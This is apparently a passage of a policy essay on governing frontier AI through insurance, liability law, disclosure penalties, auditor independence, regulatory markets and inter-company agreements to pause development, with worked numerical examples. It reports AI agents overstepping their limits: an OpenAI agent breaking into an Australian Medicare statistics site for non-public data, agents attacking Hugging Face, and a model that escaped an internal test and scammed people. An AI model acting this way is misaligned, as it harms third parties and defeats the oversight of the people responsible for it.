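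Car insurance shows how insurers can encourage safety. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry it, and insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that these ratings stay accurate because insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong. An AI developer that pays for its own safety certificate, by contrast, would prefer a favorable one to an accurate one.

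The main obstacle is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. If the insurer can't tell whether a company has the safeguards, it has to charge the same price either way, and the company saves $8 million by leaving them out. The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. Here it would have to exceed $533 million before the safeguards paid for themselves, and the company has only $450 million, so the insurer has to inspect the safeguards.

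According to Trout, insurers also set safety conditions, refuse claims after gross negligence, pay for research and lobby for stricter laws. In his terms, insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if these efforts reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. Both outcomes have occurred. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread better technology, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and conceal information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because companies face little market discipline for those.

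Insurers have more trouble when losses strike all their clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $1 billion, and collects $20 million a year from each. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect two a year, and there will be more than seven only about once in a thousand years. With $7 billion, it can almost always pay. But if all the clients use the same underlying model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer faces no claims in 98% of years and $100 billion of claims in the other 2%. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs about fourteen times as much money to survive a bad year.

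### What insurers would cover in 2026

With AI, insurers worry about the second kind of loss. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI from standard liability policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked American regulators for permission to do so. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of the technology. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January, a unit of the data company Verisk, which writes the standard forms most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes bodily injury as well as claims such as defamation,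 while the other leaves bodily injury covered.

Specialist AI insurance is small compared with what AI companies might owe. Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, offers a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. That would pay 5% of the loss in the worked example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth".

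Even a small policy can be useful, since insurers often run simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes before covering it. But most AI risk has no such check. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk in insurance policies is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk can't charge less for reducing it. Exclusions make the risk visible, but they leave victims dependent on whatever the company can pay.

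*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the American government start requiring insurers to price severe AI risks, as it has long required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The results would be rough, but a regulator could at least see where insurers' estimates differ most.

### A mutual insurer and the nuclear precedents

If ordinary insurers won't cover catastrophes, AI companies could insure each other. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, in the Lawfare article *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's accidents and pay for shared safety research. Their precedent is America's oldest mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It spread methods of fire prevention and encouraged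 people to build with brick, according to their earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

Suppose four companies with $450 million each form a mutual and divide every loss equally. Each would pay $250 million towards a $1 billion disaster, which it could afford. But a member that leaves out the safeguards saves $8 million and adds only $3.75 million to its own expected payments, because the other three bear the remaining $11.25 million of the extra expected loss. The mutual therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma among its members. If they all leave out the safeguards, each expects to pay $20 million, compared with $13 million, including the safeguards, if they all keep them.

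A mutual also gives its members a strong reason to keep one another careful. The other three would gain by paying up to 11.25 for inspections that kept the fourth careful, and as rival developers they know what to look for. They could expel a careless member or charge it 15 more. This is the best argument for a mutual over an ordinary insurer. But a mutual couldn't cover four disasters at once, which would cost 4,000, because its members have only 1,800 between them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore suggests combining a mutual with government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

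Trout doubts that the companies would set up such a mutual voluntarily. His 2025 article recommends a law that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, push them towards a single specialised insurer and bar each from using an insurer it wholly owns. But if membership of a single mutual were compulsory and existing members could refuse a newcomer or set its premium, they could use safety as an excuse to keep out a competitor. A public authority would therefore need to hear appeals.

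American nuclear power offers two partial models for AI. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much a nuclear company could owe after an accident and required it to buy insurance up to that limit. Congress later added a layer of coverage to which every reactor operator contributes if any plant has a serious accident. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on the Act to propose a similar structure, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest.

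Weil rejects Price–Anderson as a model for AI. He notes that it came with strict rules for reactors, which regulators knew how to make safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The worked example supports his concern about incentives, because a $450 million liability cap would give the richest company the same reason to skip the safeguards as the company with only $450 million in assets. A cap helps victims if it comes with guaranteed payment, but the company needs another reason to be careful.

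The other model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The industry founded INPO that December to improve safety at every plant, since a failure at one had hurt all of them. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends something similar for AI, but warns that companies can use such bodies to form a cartel or improve their image. It argues that private oversight works only with transparency and the backing of a public authority.

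Many of the people who recommend AI insurance would profit from it. Rune Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and Cristian Trout is a research fellow there. Trout states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the underlying research before joining and that the company did not fund it. Testudo sells AI insurance, and the broker Marsh, which arranges insurance for businesses, has urged insurers not to exclude AI. The case for requiring developers to buy insurance doesn't depend on who makes it, but forecasts that AI companies could owe tens or hundreds of billions of dollars deserve more caution, because they come from specialist AI insurers and are hard for outsiders to check.

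### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. This is narrower than the rule for tigers, because a victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can presume either one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't. Individuals can claim only for injury, including recognised psychological harm, or for damage to private property or data.

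The United States relies mainly on state law that courts developed for other products. Strict liability already applies there to a few especially dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, and Porcaro wants to add advanced AI. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to do this if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still emerging. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

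Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on this law in its suit against OpenAI. The law doesn't create strict liability, though. The computer crime statute that LASST invokes applies to someone who gains access "knowingly and without permission", so the court may still have to decide what OpenAI knew.

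AI companies also lack the protection that helped social networks grow. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that people generally accept that the law doesn't cover text a company's own model helps to produce. By August, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios. Florida's attorney general later asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports. If the court agreed, the lawsuit would create something close to a licensing system.

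Congress has considered bills to expand AI developers' liability and bills to limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers published information about how those systems work. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan focuses on voluntary standards for the most capable models. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on AI but preserve state common law on liability, according to a company official quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

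### Is liability enough?

Weil makes the strongest case for relying on liability, which he calls the "centerpiece" of AI policy, but he wants other measures to fill the gaps. A court in one country may be unable to collect from a developer in another, and a private company may be unable to protect its models from a hostile government. Some harms are also too indirect for a lawsuit. If one company publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a third company then rushes and causes an accident, the victims could not plausibly sue the first company. Weil thinks this may justify regulating the release of such models directly.

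Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. This is essentially a negligence standard. It is easier on developers than the strict liability Weil wants, and Amodei runs a company that would have to pay. His argument for keeping lawsuits alongside regulation is still sound. Suppose a law requires the $8 million safeguards, and a company then discovers that spending another $1 million would cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. This would prevent $4 million of expected harm, but the company would have no financial reason to spend the money if obeying the law were a complete defence.

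The policy writer Dean Ball worries that liability will stop useful products. In two Hyperdimensional articles, he makes the case for limiting it. He writes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American innovation has often depended on limits on liability, including waivers for Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers. In *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, he argues that AI will support much of the economy, as electricity does, and that no developer could bear the risk of everything its customers do with it. His examples show that innovation has occurred alongside limits on liability, but not how many of those products would have failed without them.

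The strength of his objection depends on benefits that developers can't collect. The release that earned its developer 10 and had a full cost of 13 left society 3 worse off. If it also led to discoveries worth 5 to people who paid nothing, society would gain 2, but strict liability would still block it. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the discoveries. A subsidy of 5 would work here, though a government would have to identify the benefit and agree to pay for it. Without the subsidy, a negligence rule would give the better result, because the developer would buy the safeguards and release the model.

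None of these proposals gives OpenAI much of an excuse for the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball would protect developers from liability for their customers' misuse, but not a company whose model escaped during an internal test and began to scam people. Amodei's standard would make OpenAI pay if it had failed to take reasonable care, and Weil's would make it pay regardless. The harder disputes concern customers' misuse of released models and catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. The case for rules that apply before release is strongest for those catastrophes, because liability does little to deter a company that wouldn't survive to pay.

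## Getting reliable information out of companies: disclosure, audits and penalties

A regulator can stop a dangerous release only if it knows the model is dangerous, and the company that built the model usually finds out first. The company has a reason to keep quiet, because news of a fault can delay a release or drive customers away. A regulator can punish companies for hiding faults or rely on outsiders to look for faults.

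### How large a penalty has to be

Gary Becker's 1968 model of the rational offender shows how large the punishment must be. Suppose that hiding a fault is worth g to a company, that a regulator discovers it with probability p, and that the company then loses F. Hiding the fault is worth g − pF on average, so it doesn't pay if

p × F > g.

If hiding the fault is worth €10 million to the company and the regulator finds one in five hidden faults, the penalty has to exceed €50 million. A penalty of €40 million would leave the company with an average gain of €2 million from hiding it. If the company also has to give up the €10 million when caught, that amount counts towards the €50 million. Better detection reduces the penalty needed, to just over €20 million if the regulator finds half of the hidden faults.

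The EU's AI Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table shows what the maximum fine can deter when the chance of detection is one in five.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €3 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €6 million |
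| €2 billion | €60 million | €12 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €120 million |

The maximum fine exceeds €50 million only for companies with a turnover above about €1.67 billion. For larger companies, it deters hiding a fault when the gain from doing so is up to 0.6% of turnover, or about two days' sales. Hiding a fault that would delay a major release by a month could easily be worth more than that. The European Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market, which might cost a company far more than the fine.

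A company that reports its own fault needs to face a smaller penalty than one that gets caught. With a penalty of €60 million, hiding the fault costs the company €2 million on average (10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2). If the fine for reporting the fault were more than €2 million, the company would do better to hide it.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site, though the government said that this included no personal information. Australia's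 prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had earlier dated the breach to 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for security tips, where staff found it a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

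So OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A fine for late reporting could shorten only the second delay, and it might lengthen the first. If a company must report every breach it knows about, it has a reason to search less, especially when searching billions of old runs is expensive. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to search for breaches, or to start the deadline from when a competent company would have noticed the breach.

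Australia's security agencies hadn't detected the breach before OpenAI reported it, so the chance of discovery was probably small. If it was one in fifty, and hiding the breach was worth even $1 million to OpenAI, only a penalty of more than $50 million would have made hiding it unprofitable. But its agents' attack on Hugging Face was already public, and if a second breach had leaked later, OpenAI would have seemed to be covering it up. Fear for its reputation may have led the company to report the breach when a fine could not have, though it was slow to do so.

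Governments can be slow too. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, received the email nine days before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. Federal auditors found that the agency reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

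In September, OpenAI said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. It had taken about 20 business days to send the Medicare email. OpenAI set the new deadlines itself and can change them.

### What silence and openness reveal

People can infer a bad result from a company's silence, but only if they know the company has a result to report. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1981. Suppose five companies take the same safety test and score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know that all five took it, and nobody can fake a score. If no company publishes its score, customers assume each one scored the average, 60, so the companies with 80 and 100 publish. The remaining three average 40, so the company with 60 publishes. That leaves an average of 30, so the company with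 40 publishes too. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and customers can work out its score.

This reasoning fails if a silent company might have no result to disclose. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of having taken the test. Customers then assume a score of about 51 for a silent company, because most silent companies are untested, and a company that scored 40 can hide among them. Similarly, the Australians learned nothing from OpenAI's silence about Medicare in August, because they didn't know there had been a breach. If companies had to list the tests they had run, customers could infer more from withheld results.

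Published information also has to be checkable. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report some serious incidents (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with this law but treats another as the real one. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

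A company can also signal that it is careful by doing something that would be too risky for a careless one, such as admitting outside evaluators. Suppose any company gains 30 from a reputation for safety and loses 10 in staff time and exposed secrets by admitting evaluators. The evaluators find nothing serious at a careful company, so it gains 20 overall. At a careless company, they have a 60% chance of finding and publishing a serious fault, which would make the company lose 20 instead of gaining 30. Its expected payoff from admitting them is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 20 − 10 = −10, so it keeps them out, and the public can tell the two companies apart.

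This signal works because evaluators are likely to find the careless company's fault and are free to publish it. The cost of 10 doesn't separate the two companies, because both pay it. If the evaluators' chance of finding the fault were below 40%, the careless company would admit them too. If it could veto their report, it would gain 20 like the careful company, and admitting evaluators would no longer show which company was careful.

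### Why a client shouldn't choose its auditor

An auditor can profit from hiding a fault when the client decides whether to rehire it. Suppose it finds a serious fault at a client whose future business is worth $2 million in profit. Reporting the fault would lose that business. Hiding it would keep the business, with a 5% chance of exposure that would cost the auditor $10 million. The expected penalty is only $0.5 million, so the auditor does better by lying. If somebody else decided who got next year's work, a false report would earn the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty would deter it. A client that chooses its own auditor can also shop around for a dishonest one, even if nine in ten are honest.

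Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors could serve a factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for filing false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

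The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the engineers. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

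Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked some factories under the old system. The table shows how many readings of airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Factories | Auditors' readings | Engineers' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

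The factories also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Becker's condition explains this pattern, since accurate reports changed behaviour where a bad report led to a heavy penalty. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

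The evidence that the reform improved reporting is stronger than the evidence that it reduced pollution. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

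Copying the reform for AI would be harder. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Re-checks would work better for simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run. There are also few auditors, and each would need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

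### Letting private regulators compete

*Regulatory markets* are a proposal to create more of the missing expertise. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules, but could choose which one and switch later. A private regulator for self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely.

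Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the details to industry standards bodies gives political choices to people who are not accountable to voters. Under one international standard, companies set their own fairness goals and assess themselves against them, which leaves the difficult decisions to the companies. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make the political choices and private regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of carrying them out.

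As in Gujarat, though, the regulated company chooses and pays its own inspector. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. This works if the government can see the results. It can count car crashes, but catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators by. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those of a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lax regulator still has a 95% chance of having had no disasters, compared with 99.5% for the strict one.

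*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay these regulators. In its model, a thorough regulator spends 1 more than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. Companies can see which kind they face. Under a bounty, the government pays the regulator 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. Under a "vigilant incentive", the paper's term, the government pays 1.2 for every company except an unsafe one the regulator missed. The table shows the regulator's average profit.

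| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take care only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never take care | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always take care | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The most important row is the first, where a thorough regulator deters its companies from being careless, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators therefore stop being thorough, and companies stop taking care. The vigilant incentive instead pays regulators for the deterrence itself. In simulations, no regulator stayed thorough under bounties, whereas many did under vigilant incentives. Some did not because, as the other rows show, a regulator doesn't profit from being thorough when companies ignore its scrutiny or would be careful anyway.

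The model assumes that the government finds out whenever a regulator misses something. If it finds out only with probability d, a lax regulator facing the companies in the first row keeps 1.2 × (1 − d) on average, while a thorough one still earns 0.2. The regulator then earns more by being thorough only if d is above 83%. In general, the payment times d has to exceed the cost of being thorough. This is Becker's condition again, with the regulator as the potential offender. If the government discovered one in five missed faults, it would have to pay more than 5. Bova and colleagues agree that the government needs to monitor AI companies itself, so it would still have to pay for expertise under a regulatory market.

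### What California requires

On 9 September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state give official credentials to "independent verification organizations" that apply voluntarily. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. Under the independence rules described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not assess their own earlier work, assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months, or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

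Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, so companies can still assess themselves, which the laws' sponsors said they shouldn't do. Companies have an incentive to hire an auditor mainly because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm, and that makes a lenient auditor more valuable to them. The independence rules exclude obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still sell their services to the companies they assess, as they did in Gujarat.

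OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Another new but narrower law, SB 1119, does require companion chatbot operators to get independent child-safety audits, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports.

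Governor Gavin Newsom has since moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order of 18 September also raises the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside the most advanced AI companies. That would go further than either law, especially if the state chose the auditors.

### Evaluators inside the company

Companies have begun to admit outsiders without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These outside assessors would work inside the company, where they would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

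Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat results support their argument, because an evaluator with more to lose than a single contract has even more reason to please the client.

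The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, is more convincing. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what they cover. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

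Other evaluators get weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. As in the earlier example, a careless company could offer access on those terms without risk to itself, so the offer is weak evidence of Anthropic's safety. METR's access is a much better signal because METR has the right to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open.

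Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the companies have fallen short of it. He partly blames trade secrets, which companies want to protect even when they have no safety problem to hide. The same information can be valuable to a rival and essential for judging a model's risks. Public disputes over redactions help because readers at least learn that something is missing.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, while METR's staff will struggle just to keep up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but the objection is sound. If evaluators have too little time to find most of the serious faults, a careless company risks little by letting them in.

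More staff would help. So would following Gujarat's example, with a public body choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on AI companies, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was assessing. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of runs. No outside team could repeat that search in full, but a small team could re-check a random sample to look for anything the company had missed.

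## Agreements between companies to hold back

An evaluator inside an AI company can also reassure rivals that the company is keeping an agreement to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down together, and a company that slows down needs to know that the others have too. Whether such an agreement lasts depends on how much each company could gain by breaking it and how soon the others would notice.

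### Why a company might keep its word

Suppose two companies in a prisoner's dilemma agree to be careful with every release. Each gets 3 per period while both keep the agreement. A company that breaks it gets 4 per period until its rival notices. From then on, both are hasty and get 1 per period.

Let δ be the value a company puts on a payoff in the next period, as a share of the same payoff now. If the rival notices a breach before the next period,

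- keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), and
- breaking it is worth 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 for keeping the agreement and 4 − 3δ for breaking it. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least one third.

If the breach stays hidden for four periods, the company gets 4 in each of those periods and 1 in every later period. Breaking the agreement is then worth 4 − 3δ⁴ on the same scale. The company does at least as well by keeping the agreement only if δ⁴ is at least one third, which means δ is at least 0.76.

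| Periods before the rival notices | Smallest δ at which companies keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

The number δ depends on both how much a company values future profit and how likely it thinks the contest is to continue. A company that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, but sees a 50% chance that the contest will be over by then, has a δ of 0.45. It would keep an agreement if its rival noticed breaches at once, but would break the agreement if it could hide a breach for two periods.

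Discovery may also be a matter of luck. If inspectors find a breach with probability d in each period, one period of cheating gains the company 1 and risks a loss of 2 in every later period. Cheating doesn't pay if 2dδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d).

With a one-in-five chance of discovery, δ has to be at least 0.71. With no chance of discovery, δ would have to be 1, so no company with any doubt about the future would keep the agreement.

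Verification can therefore make up for impatience, but only to a point. When a company's δ is below one third, even instant discovery doesn't deter it from breaking the agreement, because it cares too little about what happens next. A company that expects one release to decide the contest cares this little about later rounds.

False alarms are another danger. With a δ of 0.8, an agreement that both companies keep is worth 15 to each of them. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in one period out of ten, and a report ends the agreement, its value falls to about 12. The companies could instead retaliate for a single period. A company that really cheated would then lose 1.6, still more than the 1 it gained.

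### Signing only if the others sign

Repetition can sustain an agreement, but somebody has to join first. An assurance contract binds each signatory only once enough others have signed. The offer to build a joint laboratory was one, since each company got its money back unless all three signed.

In the stag hunt, a company that is hasty while its rival is careful gets only 2. In this example, both companies are now hasty and get 1 each. A contract commits them to be careful if both sign it.

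| One company's choice | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 1 |
| Sign an ordinary assurance contract | 3 | 1 |
| Sign one with a bonus of 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Signing the ordinary contract is safe because it never commits a company to being careful alone. But a company that expects its rival to refuse gets 1 whether or not it signs, so both refusing is still an equilibrium. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract as a remedy. A sponsor promises a bonus to anyone who signs if the contract fails for lack of signatures. With a bonus of 0.5, signing is each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both sign and the sponsor pays nothing. The bonus must stay below 4 here, or the companies would do better to agree that one will refuse and then split the other's bonus.

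A contract solves the stag hunt, because neither company has a reason to cheat once both have signed. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs for signing are the same, so both companies still sign, but each can then get 4 by breaking the contract. To prevent this, the contract needs a penalty of more than 1 for haste, or the companies need to have enough future dealings with each other to replace the penalty.

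Agreements to hold back are harder to sustain in a race with one winner. In the 2013 race model, suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ and e both equal 1. A contract for complete safety would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, so both would sign. If one team then secretly lowered its safety level to 0.82, it would win two times in three and its expected payoff would rise to 0.54. The chance of disaster would rise from zero to 12%. The other team would have no later race in which to retaliate, so an outside body would have to enforce the contract.

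Some companies would refuse to sign. In the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, a leader far ahead of its rival sometimes does best to pause even if the rival races. The rival then has no reason to sign, because it benefits from the leader's pause either way. Nor would a bonus have persuaded company C to sign, because the laboratory left it worse off when charges were equal.

### What the companies have done

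OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety policies that make their caution depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to weaken its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

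Under both changes, how careful a company is depends on what its rivals do. This can support cooperation if it works like the threat in the repeated game, where each company knows that if it rushes, the other will stop holding back. But neither text includes a way for rivals to show that they are being careful, and a company can also use a rival's haste as an excuse to rush.

The pauses of 2026 began when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model after the July attack on Hugging Face (Holland & Knight, *AI Pacing Agreements*). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller,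 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of Amodei's proposal within hours.

None of the later pauses was part of an agreement. These are the main pauses that companies carried out, with what each company has disclosed about the cost. Pretraining is the first long stage of building a model, when the model learns to predict text.

| When in 2026 | What the company did | Length | Cost disclosed |
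|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks | No figure |
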